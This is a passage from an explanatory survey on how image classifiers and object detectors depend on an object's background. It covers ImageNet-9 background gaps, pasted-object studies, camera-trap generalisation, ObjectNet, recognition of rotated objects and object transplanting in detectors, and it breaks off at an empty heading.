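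A high score is also easy to overinterpret, because a classifier that can label an image from the background alone may not need the background when the object is visible. Suppose a classifier outputs "cow" whenever it detects either a muzzle or a pasture. It labels every empty pasture "cow", so it scores 100% on pasture photographs with the cows removed. But if a cow's muzzle is visible, it outputs "cow" on grass, sand or snow, so changing the background makes no difference.

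Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, showed this with language models. The models had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70 per cent of the time, and one that saw both was right 91 per cent of the time. The researchers then took examples solvable from simple cues and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would have repeated its old answer. The model that saw both sentences gave the new answer more than 75 per cent of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42 per cent of the time for the sixth.

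Shaya's radar images show why the same mistake is easy to make with pictures. Networks scored 87.3 per cent on the vehicle alone, 63.3 per cent on the background alone and 90.8 per cent on the whole image. The first two figures add up to 150.6 per cent, so at least half of the test images could be recognised from either part alone. On those images, a correct answer from the whole-image network doesn't show which part it used.

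Shaya then trained networks on two kinds of terrain and tested them on three others. The network given whole images scored 22.8 per cent, and the network given only the vehicles scored 30.8 per cent. Both received the same vehicle pixels, so the unfamiliar background most likely lowered the whole-image network's score. This is evidence that the network used the background even when the vehicle was in view.

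## Putting objects on other backgrounds

Researchers can measure background reliance with a single network, which is more direct than comparing two networks as Shaya did. They cut an object out of its photograph, paste it onto different backgrounds and compare the network's outputs. The object's pixels stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the new background or from the pasting, and these effects are hard to tell apart.

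### The control for pasting

ImageNet-9, the nine-class set from the background-only tests, also has versions that recombine objects and backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues cut out each object along its GrabCut outline and pasted it onto a tiled background from another photograph. In the same-class version, a dog gets a background from another picture of a dog. In the random-class version, the background comes from a randomly chosen class, so it carries no information about the label. The next-class version puts the classes in a fixed order and gives each object a background from the class after its own, so every dog, for example, gets a background from the same wrong class.

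Xiao and colleagues define the background gap (BG-gap) as accuracy on the same-class pictures minus accuracy on the random-class pictures. They don't use the original photographs as the baseline because the random-class pictures have flaws that could lower accuracy even if the network did not use the background. The cut-outs have rough edges and sometimes a fringe of the old background, and the tiled scenery looks odd. The same-class pictures have the same flaws, but their backgrounds suit the objects.

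They report these results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained either on all of ImageNet or only on the ImageNet pictures that belong to the nine classes:

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background of its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
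| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks lose similar amounts, 19.9 and 20.7 percentage points, between the whole photographs and the random-class pictures. The ImageNet network loses 13.9 of its points when the object moves to another background of its own class, while the nine-class network loses only 6.4 that way. Without this same-class control, the two networks would look equally reliant on backgrounds.

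The gap slightly understates the difference between a right and a wrong background, because a class drawn at random from nine is the object's own class one time in nine. If s is the accuracy on backgrounds of the right class and w the accuracy on backgrounds of a wrong one, the random-class accuracy is s/9 + 8w/9, and the gap is

s − (s/9 + 8w/9) = (8/9) × (s − w)

The difference s − w is therefore 9/8 of the gap, or about 6.8 points for the ImageNet network and 16.1 for the nine-class network. The nine-class network scored 71.2 per cent on the next-class pictures, where the background never matches the object's class, 18.7 points below its same-class score.

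For comparison, Xiao and colleagues tested a network trained on tiled backgrounds without any objects. It scored 45.8 per cent on the same-class pictures and 17.1 per cent on the random-class ones, a gap of 28.7 points. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds had almost no gap.

A network can have a small gap without being accurate on strange backgrounds. On the random-class pictures, the ImageNet network is only 0.7 points better than the nine-class network. Its gap is smaller because it scores 7.6 points lower when the background is suitable, so it seems to gain less from a suitable background. Training on 144 fine categories instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3.

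Testing the network on objects against plain black helps to separate how much a background can raise accuracy from how much it can lower it. The nine-class network scored 84.1 per cent on these images. Compared with black, a background of the right class raised its accuracy by 5.8 points, and a random background lowered it by 8.5. These estimates are only rough, because a black background is itself unusual and may lower accuracy somewhat.

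Researchers still compare new models on the same-class and random-class pictures. *LeVLJEPA* compares vision-language encoders this way, training a simple classifier on each encoder's output for whole ImageNet-9 photographs. These classifiers learn only nine classes, and Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that such training can widen the gap. Their gaps are therefore safer to compare with one another than with an ordinary ImageNet network's.

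### The worst background

Xiao and colleagues also checked, for each object, whether any background from another class made the network output that background's class, for instance "insect" for a dog in front of a flower taken from an insect image. Such a background existed for 87.5 per cent of the objects. The most effective insect background made the network output "insect" for 52 per cent of the objects from other classes, but few backgrounds were nearly as effective.

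The figure of 87.5 per cent is easy to misread as an error rate. In fact, the nine-class ResNet-50 named about three quarters of the objects correctly on random-class backgrounds. The two results are compatible because a search through many backgrounds turns up rare failures. Suppose that each background has one chance in 1,000 of changing the answer, independently of the others. A single random background would then hardly ever matter, but a researcher who tries 2,000 of them will find at least one that works with probability

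1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Real backgrounds aren't independent in this way, but the worst-case figure still can't fall as the researcher tries more of them. It is the relevant figure if somebody can choose the background to cause an error. The average is a better guide for backgrounds that come up by chance. Neither figure predicts accuracy on ordinary photographs, where most objects are in familiar places.

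Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, measured accuracy in a case between the average and the worst. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO. Each pairing gave every kind of object a different background, such as the sea for trucks, so there were 40,320 possible pairings. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing, then tested it on 20 other classifiers and new photographs. Accuracy was 50.3 per cent on random pairings and 43.7 per cent on the hardest one.

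Li controlled for the effect of pasting by putting each object back onto its own surroundings. The result covers only the 14 classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by at most 8 in 800 after this step, but including all 20 makes little difference.

Much of the 6.6-point loss came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. Airplane accuracy was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower in front of clouds. Dog accuracy fell by at most about 2 points on any background. Rarity doesn't fully explain the pattern, since 37 per cent of COCO's airplane pictures contain a building, while only 2 per cent of its truck pictures contain the sea. However, the classifiers learned from ImageNet, where these proportions may differ.

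### Photographs that needed their background

Xiao and colleagues estimated how many photographs a network would get wrong without their original backgrounds, which an average gap also doesn't show. They compared the network's answers on the whole photograph, on the object with a random-class background, and on the tiled background alone. If the network was right on the whole photograph but wrong once the object had a random background, they counted the original background as required. This was true of about 35 per cent of the photographs. In about 3 per cent, the original background misled a network that could recognise the object on another background.

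The estimate of 35 per cent is probably too high, because it doesn't use the same-class control. The network was trained on the original, smaller ImageNet-9. It scored 86.0 per cent on whole photographs, 73.8 per cent on the same-class pictures and 53.6 per cent on the random-class ones, so it lost about 12 points even when the new background came from the same class. Some of the photographs that seemed to need their background must have been misclassified because of the pasting or the tiling. The test also put each object on only one random background, and the network might have recognised it on another.

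### Real scenes and plain backgrounds

ImageNet-9's broad classes and tiled scenery make it a somewhat artificial test. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) kept ImageNet's original categories and used more natural backgrounds. They took objects from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with the objects' outlines marked, and pasted them onto real scenes, textures, and white, black and random-noise backgrounds. They also had people rate the quality of the cut-outs for each category.

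The most robust of Piekarek and Szyc's 13 networks, ConvNeXt-L, scored 84.8 per cent on the unaltered photographs, 79.5 on the plain backgrounds and 75.3 on the real ones. AlexNet fell from 58.1 to 37.9 on plain backgrounds and 32.7 on real ones. With only the best-rated cut-outs, ConvNeXt-L lost 4.9 points on real backgrounds instead of 9.5, so poor cut-outs probably explain part of its loss. Piekarek and Szyc highlight a decline of 6.4 points, which lies between these two figures.

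ImageNet-BG has no same-class control, so its losses relative to the unaltered photographs include any loss caused by the pasting itself. Comparing real backgrounds with plain ones is better, because the object is pasted in both. All 13 networks scored 3 to 9 points lower on the real backgrounds. This could be because the scenes suggested other categories or made the object harder to pick out.

Piekarek and Szyc report that accuracy, averaged over the networks, fell from 98.4 to 10.2 per cent for maypoles and from 95.6 to 15.4 per cent for rugby balls. However, the raters had judged the maypole cut-outs questionable, and a maypole without its ribbons and dancers may be little more than a pole. Accuracy rose on real backgrounds for other categories, such as tractors (from 71.4 to 83.0 per cent) and loudspeakers (from 62.2 to 80.1 per cent). Cutting out a loudspeaker may help by removing other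 objects that a network could have named instead.

### Mismatch by degrees

A random-class background may suit an object fairly well or not at all. ImageNet-9 counts both a bird's branch and a motorway as wrong backgrounds for a lizard, although the branch looks plausible. Bersch and colleagues replaced this right-or-wrong division with a scale. Their collection, ImageNet-OOC1k, consists of the inpainted scenes described earlier and a library of cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet categories.

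The scale uses the same comparison of categories as the background-only tests. If uᵢ and uⱼ are a classifier's last-layer weight lists for categories i and j, the distance between the categories is

D = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. D is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues computed these distances for ten networks, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked all the other categories by their distance from the original object, so if that object was a hen, other birds come first.

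They pasted objects from the whole range of ranks onto 260 backgrounds and tested 35 models on the resulting 953,862 pictures. Accuracy fell steadily with distance for every model. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 farthest categories than for the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

Part of this loss is because the objects at large distances are, on average, harder to recognise on any background. Bersch and colleagues still found an average loss of 9.9 points after adjusting for the difficulty of each cut-out and background, and for the object's size and position. Because a cut-out might stand out more against an unsuitable scene, they also measured differences in brightness and colour across the object's edge in a separate sample. Including these measurements barely changed the slope.

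Accuracy fell with distance on average, but it tended to rise on 76 of the 260 backgrounds, and the trend was strong on 25 of these. Most backgrounds with a strong decline were nature scenes, while rises were more common in human surroundings such as rooms and streets. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that nature scenes create firmer expectations about what belongs in them.

The differences between backgrounds may instead arise because ImageNet networks tend to recognise animals more accurately than manufactured objects. If the nearest categories to a forest scene are mostly animals and the farthest are mostly manufactured objects, accuracy would fall with distance even if the forest had no effect. For a living room, the order would be reversed and accuracy would rise with distance. Bersch and colleagues address this problem in their overall result by adjusting for each cut-out's difficulty,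 but they describe no such adjustment for their scores of individual backgrounds.

### What the distance measures

The title of the study refers to "semantic distance", but the steady decline depends on taking the distances from classifiers. Bersch and colleagues sorted the same pictures in several other ways:

| Source of the distances | Accuracy from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Last-layer weights of ten ImageNet classifiers | Falls steadily, by 14.5 points |
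| New classifiers trained on top of three other networks | Falls, by 12.0 points |
| Visual similarity of example photographs | Falls, then rises to about 2 points above the start |
| CLIP's representation of the category names | Falls, then rises above the start |
| Number of steps between categories in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree | Falls, then rises |

Eight of the ten networks that supplied the weights were also among the 35 tested, so the result could be circular. The overlap doesn't seem to explain the result, because models from unrelated families still lost 13.3 points on average. The new classifiers in the second row also show a decline, although they too learned from ImageNet labels.

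Some decline is expected because of how classifiers compute scores. The score for category k is uₖ · h, usually plus a constant, where uₖ is the category's weight vector and h is the network's feature vector for the picture. Suppose h is the sum of an object part and a background part, and a hen's background contributes a vector in the direction of the weight vector for "hen". If all the weight vectors have the same length, this background adds most to the score for "hen" and progressively less to the scores of categories whose weight vectors are farther away. For an object at rank 500, 500 other categories, including "hen", then gain more from the background than the correct category does.

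*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) supports the assumption, at least for some models, that a model's output for an object pasted into a scene is roughly the sum of its outputs for the object and the scene separately. It compares the two using 300,000 such pictures. The match was closer for the vision-language models CLIP and SigLIP2 than for networks trained on ImageNet labels, which make up much of the ImageNet-OOC1k test.

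On this account, the decline is still evidence of background reliance, because a network that ignored the background would have no such part in h. But the decline isn't evidence that recognition depends on how different the object and scene are in meaning. The curves for category names and WordNet suggest that it doesn't, at least in any simple way.

### Found by the patches, lost in the answer

Bersch and colleagues also looked for where the right answer gets lost inside a vision transformer. They analysed ViT-B/16, which normally applies its last layer only to the summary token, an extra token that collects information from all the patches. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply the same layer to any of the 196 patches, at any stage, to see which category the patch's contents most resemble.

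ViT-B/16 correctly classified 57.2 per cent of 75,000 of the composite pictures. In another 14.1 per cent, at least 20 patches matched the object's category at the end, but the network's answer was wrong. Bersch and colleagues call these cases "found but lost", and they make up a third of the errors. In these cases, the correct category was usually the network's second choice. The patches moved closer to the object's category up to the last layer, while the summary token moved away from it in that layer. The researchers suggest that the network detects the object but fails to use this evidence in its answer.

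This explains at most part of the errors and little of the decline with distance. Most of that decline came from pictures in which fewer than 20 patches matched the object's category. The summary token also cannot be the whole cause, because a transformer without one, which averages its patches instead, had about as many found-but-lost cases (14.9 per cent).

The final patches also carry information from other parts of the picture, so treating them as separate views of small areas is misleading. The pasted objects cover about a tenth of the picture on average, or roughly 20 patches, but when ViT-B/16 clearly recognised the object, an average of 142 patches matched its category. Most of these patches must have received the information from elsewhere.

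Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found that information about the background spreads in a similar way. They ran a network on a picture with a cue, such as a particular background, and on a matching picture without it. Then they copied the network's internal values at the cue's location from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In early layers, this largely undid the cue's effect on the answer. In later layers, it had little effect, because the cue's influence no longer depended on that location. The later-layer values at the object's location may therefore contain information from the background, and vice versa.

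To test whether the lost answers could be recovered, Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule that replaces the network's first choice with its second. The rule applies when the two scores are close, the categories are far apart on the distance scale, and the patches matching the second choice form a tighter cluster one layer before the end. It recovered 4,277 found-but-lost answers and corrected 428 other errors, but made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain is (4,277 + 428 − 456) / 75,000, or 5.7 percentage points.

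Bersch and colleagues chose the rule's thresholds on the same 75,000 pictures, so this figure is an in-sample estimate. A looser setting gained 6.5 points but made more than three times as many correct answers wrong as the chosen setting did. Applied unchanged to four other transformers, the chosen rule gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points, which probably better indicates how well it generalises. In the smallest of these models, it made more correct answers wrong than it recovered found-but-lost ones, and produced a net gain only because it happened to correct other errors.

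The recovery shows that the patches contain useful information about the object that the final answer doesn't reflect. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show why the network failed to use that information. The rule may also work better because of how they made the pictures. Each one has a single compact object pasted onto a background that fills the rest of the frame, so a preference for compact clusters will often favour the object. In an ordinary photograph of a valley with a dog in it, the same preference could replace a correct "valley" with "dog". To test the proposed mechanism, researchers would have to change how the network combines its patches, without changing the patches themselves, and see whether the right answer returns.

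## Photographs of objects in unusual places and positions

An unedited photograph of an object in an unusual place avoids the cutting and pasting flaws of a composite, but researchers can no longer keep the object's pixels the same across backgrounds. A cow on a beach is usually a different cow from the one on the pasture, seen from another angle, at another distance and in other light. Any of these differences can change a network's prediction.

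The original cow pictures come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, and printed its five most confident labels for each. For the cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach picture it returned "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", and for the other its labels included "mammal" but not "cow". The beach labels are correct, and "cow" could have been the sixth label. The pictures illustrate reliance on background well, but they don't measure it.

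### Familiar animals, unfamiliar cameras

The study's main experiment used camera traps, which biologists fix in place and which take a photograph when a passing animal's heat or motion triggers them. The background at each location hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as bobcats and coyotes. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on images from ten of the locations, and tested it on nine others. To measure its accuracy at familiar locations, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days.

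| What the network received | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping to the box removes most of the background and roughly halves the difference. The network still makes more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones, so scenery outside the box can't be the whole explanation. The 10.6-point reduction also doesn't measure the effect of that scenery, because the network receives every image at the same size, so a distant bobcat takes up much more of the input after cropping.

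Locations also differ in camera angle, surrounding plants, mix of species, and whether the camera uses infrared or a white flash. If one rock face appears mostly with coyotes, a network can learn to treat that rock face as evidence for "coyote", which doesn't help elsewhere. Beery and colleagues point out that the overall mix of species is similar in the two test sets, so a shift in the mix probably doesn't account for the loss. But a network could still learn the mix at each familiar location.

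The test at familiar locations was also unusually easy, because Beery and colleagues deliberately drew the training and test pictures from alternating days. When they instead split the pictures at a single date, changes in vegetation and species made the familiar locations harder too.

Training on more pictures from the same places helped little. With cropped boxes, a quarter of the images gave 80.6 per cent accuracy at new locations, half gave 83.0 and all gave 83.4.

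Models found animals at new locations more reliably than they named them. Two object detectors scored about 77 mAP at familiar locations and about 71 at new ones. Each camera trigger produces up to five frames, roughly a second apart. When the researchers kept only the most confident detection from each burst, the scores rose to about 85 at familiar locations and 84 at new ones. The same method helped the classifier much less on whole photographs, where its error was still 17.7 per cent at familiar locations and 34.5 per cent at new ones.

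### Household objects in randomly chosen rooms

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) assigned settings at random for *ObjectNet*, whereas camera traps record animals wherever they happen to be. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app specified the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations for the object, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. An outline of a box on the screen showed the required position. The workers saw no example pictures, which might have steered them towards typical-looking objects.

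The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the researchers kept 50,000. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of screens, taken by workers who didn't have the object. The final collection covers 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. Because the room was chosen at random, it should provide little information about the object. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that some correlations remain, for instance because people hold some objects more often than others.

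Six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), all scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on photographs of the 113 shared classes than on ImageNet's own pictures of those classes. ResNet-152 named 29 per cent of the objects correctly. Seven people, asked which objects were present in each scene, were right about 95 per cent of the time.

Barbu and colleagues also tried to divide the drop in accuracy among its causes. For each class, they ranked the rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across all classes. The best and worst rooms differed by 15 points. The same procedure gave a difference of 20 points for the object's rotation and 15 for the camera angle. They argue that accuracy would have been fairly uniform if these factors did not affect the network.

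That overlooks sampling error. The shared classes have about 164 pictures each, or 41 per room. Suppose ResNet-152 had the same 29 per cent chance of being right in every room. Its measured accuracy in a room would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) ≈ 0.071

or 7.1 points. The best and worst of four such scores differ by about 2.06 standard deviations on average, which is again 15 points. The figure is smaller for classes that the network almost always or almost never recognises, so chance may not produce the whole gap between rooms, but it could easily produce most of it. For the three camera angles, the same calculation gives about 10 of the 15 points.

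Barbu and colleagues add that keeping only the better settings mostly restores ImageNet accuracy. This has the same weakness, because settings chosen after seeing the results will include some where accuracy was high by chance. A fairer test would pick each class's best room using half of the pictures and measure accuracy on the other half. Even then, it would compare only four rooms of a house and would not measure any difference between homes in general and the settings in ImageNet.

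The researchers also retrained ResNet-152's last layer on ObjectNet pictures, which the collection's licence normally forbids. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29 to 39 per cent with eight pictures per class, and to 50 per cent with 64. In an earlier study of 11 other collections, eight pictures per class had added about 37 points on average. Barbu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the random settings rather than some peculiarity of the pictures. The experiment does show that the network's existing features don't separate these objects well, but it doesn't show whether the room, the rotation or the clutter is responsible.

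### Clutter and the single label

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks had to name one object in scenes that contained several. A network that answers "toaster" for a picture labelled "banana" is marked wrong even if the picture also contains a toaster. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures of the shared classes, and ran six networks on the boxed regions and on the whole pictures.

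Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on whole pictures. For bananas it rose from 26.9 to 70.3 per cent. However, Borji's scores on whole pictures were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, whose code was not yet available. Accuracy on the boxes was only about 10 to 15 points higher than their published scores. Borji estimates that even a gain of 30 points would leave a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet.

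Part of the original accuracy loss therefore came from the picture around the object, but "background" is too narrow a term for the cause. Cropping removes the room, removes other objects that the network could have named, and enlarges the object. Only removing the room has to do with a misleading setting. Removing the other objects matters partly because of scoring, since a network that names one of them is marked wrong. Borji's impression was that ObjectNet pictures contain more objects than ImageNet pictures, though the paper gives no count.

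Some of the remaining gap may be impossible for any network to close. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, objects mostly hidden by the hand holding them, and objects that even people could hardly recognise.

### ObjectNet scores since 2019

The 40-to-45-point loss describes the networks of 2012 to 2018. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), which introduces an image and video model trained on social media posts, compares it with other recent models. For most of them, researchers froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labels. They then tested the classifier on both collections:

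| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 20.9 points |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 points |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 points |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 points |
| Xray | 89.3% | 83.8% | 5.5 points |

The comparison with 2019 is close but not exact. The ImageNet scores here cover all 1,000 categories, while Barbu and colleagues used only the shared ones, which they found slightly harder than average.

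Vision-language models can also classify pictures without being trained on ImageNet's labels, by choosing the category name that best matches each picture. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2 per cent for its largest model on the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, compared with 85.4 per cent on ImageNet itself. The higher score doesn't show that ObjectNet is easier, because the model had only 113 classes to choose from, compared with 1,000 for ImageNet. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, it scored 79.0 per cent.

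A higher score has at least two possible explanations. The newer models may depend less on an object's surroundings and position, or the surroundings and positions may no longer be unfamiliar to them. Xray was trained on billions of pictures and videos that people had posted. These probably include many untidy bedrooms, so a kettle on a bed may not be as rare in them as it is in ImageNet.

### Odd poses in ordinary places

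ObjectNet changed both the location and the rotation of objects. To study rotation separately, Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 3D models of 17 objects, including a forklift, a park bench and an airliner. They rotated each object in steps of two degrees around several axes and showed it against either one of two photographs of its usual surroundings or a plain grey background. The object and its lighting stayed the same throughout, so the comparison isolates pose, which ordinary photographs can't do, but the pictures are artificial.

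All 38 networks were less accurate when the object was more than 10 degrees from upright. The drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaged 29.5. Accuracy was lowest at around 90 degrees, where the best network mistook a cannon for a harp or a guillotine. That network, a version of EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images, also had the smallest drop.

The background also affected accuracy. Abbas and Deny compared rotating the object alone with rotating the whole picture. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright. The strongest did better when it rotated with the object, and only they improved when plain grey replaced the background. Abbas and Deny suggest that weaker networks get useful information from an upright background, while the strongest lose accuracy because the background and the tilted object don't fit together. The best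 EfficientNet was trained on rotated pictures, which offers a simpler explanation for why it did better when the whole picture was rotated. But SWAG, another of the strongest networks, showed the same difference without that training.

Accuracy dropped less on real photographs. Abbas and Deny used frames from CO3D, a collection of videos people took while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy on ten categories was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected to resemble ImageNet. Walking around an object doesn't turn it upside down, so these views are probably less extreme than the rendered ones.

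### How long people need

People can usually recognise a chair on its side, but they need time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects without a background and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each picture. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering coloured noise to interrupt further processing. Everyone then repeated the task without a time limit and took an average of two seconds per picture.

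| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so a network could reach about the 67.1 per cent observed by recognising a third of the rotated objects and guessing the rest. The objects were shown without scenery, so scenery can't account for any of the 32.5-point loss.

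The benefit of extra viewing time is clearest between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because only the duration changed. When there was no time limit, people could also see the two names while they looked at the picture, and they had seen the same pictures before. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have had a negligible effect.

The choice of pictures favoured people over the networks. Ollikka and colleagues selected nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had misidentified them, and took the wrong answer options from that network's guesses. The five networks averaged 54.2 per cent on those pictures and 80.0 per cent on the other rotated pictures, where people without a time limit were still almost perfect. The selection therefore exaggerates people's lead but doesn't fully account for it.

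At 40 milliseconds, people and networks scored about the same, but they failed on different pictures. The researchers measured this with error consistency. If two observers are right on fractions p and q of the pictures, they will both be right or both be wrong by chance on a fraction

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If two observers are both right or both wrong on a fraction c of the pictures, and would be on a fraction e if their errors were independent, their error consistency is (c − e) / (1 − e), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, two observers who are each right 70 per cent of the time have e = 0.58, so if they agree on 79 per cent of the pictures, their error consistency is 0.5. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, which people rarely did, and they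 recognised jellyfish that people struggled with. Ollikka and colleagues think that people rely more on overall structure and networks on details, but they say that testing this would require changing the objects' texture and structure separately.

The researchers also tested vision-language models available in 2024. On the rotated objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 per cent, almost as high as people scored without a time limit. GPT-4o scored 84.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5 per cent. The researchers can't say why Gemini did so well. It may have trained on more rotated objects, or even on the 3D models, which were available online.

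### Why a drop in accuracy gives only an upper limit

Suppose accuracy falls by D points between an ordinary test set and an out-of-context one. Part of the fall, B, comes from the backgrounds, and the rest, O, comes from everything else that changed:

D = B + O

If the other changes in ObjectNet lower accuracy on balance, its backgrounds must have caused less than the full 40 to 45 point drop seen in the networks of the time. The backgrounds could have caused none of it if rotation, camera angle and clutter were enough to produce the whole loss.

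Even the upper limit holds only if O is positive. Barbu and colleagues note that ObjectNet is easier than ImageNet in some ways, because its objects are mostly centred and rarely hidden. If these advantages outweighed the other difficulties, the loss due to backgrounds would be larger than the total loss. That is unlikely for the older networks, given how much they lose on rotated objects. It is harder to rule out for a model like Xray, whose total loss is only 5.5 points.

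Accuracy can also drop on new pictures that show nothing obviously unusual. In Abbas and Deny's test of ten categories, networks scored 10.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although both mostly show objects in their usual poses. A researcher who compares an out-of-context set only with ImageNet may mistake this loss for an effect of context. A better comparison uses newly collected pictures that differ mainly in setting. The CounterAnimal collection comes closer to this by sorting photographs of the same animals by background.

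Even if researchers record every factor, they may not be able to split the loss in accuracy into a separate amount for each. Abbas and Deny found that for most networks, accuracy on objects both rotated and shrunk was close to the product of the accuracies for each change alone. Suppose the same rule held for rooms and poses, and a network correctly identified 100 per cent of upright objects in an ordinary room, 80 per cent of upright objects in an odd room and 70 per cent of rotated objects in an ordinary room. It would then identify 56 per cent of rotated objects in an odd room. The odd room would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points for upright objects but only 14 for rotated ones, so even an exact measurement of the background's effect would apply only to the poses tested.

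## Objects pasted into scenes and the effect on detectors

An object detector returns a separate box for each object it finds. A researcher who pastes an elephant into a photo of a living room can therefore check whether the detector finds the elephant and whether the chair and the books, whose pixels are unchanged, keep their boxes and labels.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, call pasting objects into scenes "object transplanting". They cut an object out of one COCO photograph along its mask and pasted it into another at positions ten pixels apart. They ran a detector at every position and compared the boxes with those from the unaltered photograph. A typical pair of photographs gives about a thousand test images.

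Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes the best-known example, in which a man sits on the edge of a chair playing a video game. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, found the person, chair, couch, television and books in the original photograph. It made three kinds of error when an elephant was pasted into the scene at different positions. It missed the elephant at some positions and labelled it a chair at one. It also changed its output for objects that the elephant didn't touch, failing to detect a cup and some books it had found before and relabelling a chair as a couch.

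Rosenfeld and colleagues admit that the example may seem contrived, so they also paired photographs at random. However, they ranked the results by how many new categories the detector reported and printed only a selection, so the pictures show that the errors occur but not how often.

### How often the other boxes change

To estimate a rate, the researchers took 29 images and moved the pasted object in steps of five pixels. They paired each box from the original photograph with a box of the same category from the altered one, choosing the pairs that overlapped most. If m is the number of boxes before pasting, n the number after, and w the overlap of each pair, the matching score is

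S = Σ w / max(n − 1, m)

Subtracting 1 leaves out the elephant's own box. Suppose the original photograph has four boxes. After pasting, the cup's box disappears, the other three stay the same and the elephant gets a box. Then n = 4, m = 4 and S = 3/4. The subtraction causes a problem if the detector misses the elephant. If the detector keeps all four original boxes and adds a false one, S is 4/4 = 1, as though nothing had changed.

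A placement counts as affected if S falls below a threshold:

| Placements included | Affected at 0.5 | Affected at 0.95 | Affected at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 9% | 22.4% |

The most surprising claim is that an object can disrupt the detection of things it doesn't touch. At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object disrupts detection in 4.5 per cent of placements that cover no other object, compared with 20.6 per cent of all placements. The higher rates at 0.99 include cases where a box moved by a barely visible amount.

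It is also unclear how serious an affected placement is. By the definition in the text, the missing cup wouldn't count at a threshold of 0.5, because the score is 0.75. The caption of the results table instead defines the threshold as the smallest overlap at which two boxes match, so one missing cup could be enough for a placement to count as affected. The sample is also effectively small, because placements five pixels apart are nearly the same picture.

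In a pilot experiment for *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) pasted a bird into 50 COCO photographs without covering any existing object, and tested eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Detections other than the bird changed more often when the bird was close to an existing object (17.0 per cent of images) than when its position was random (9.8 per cent).

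### A cat labelled as a zebra

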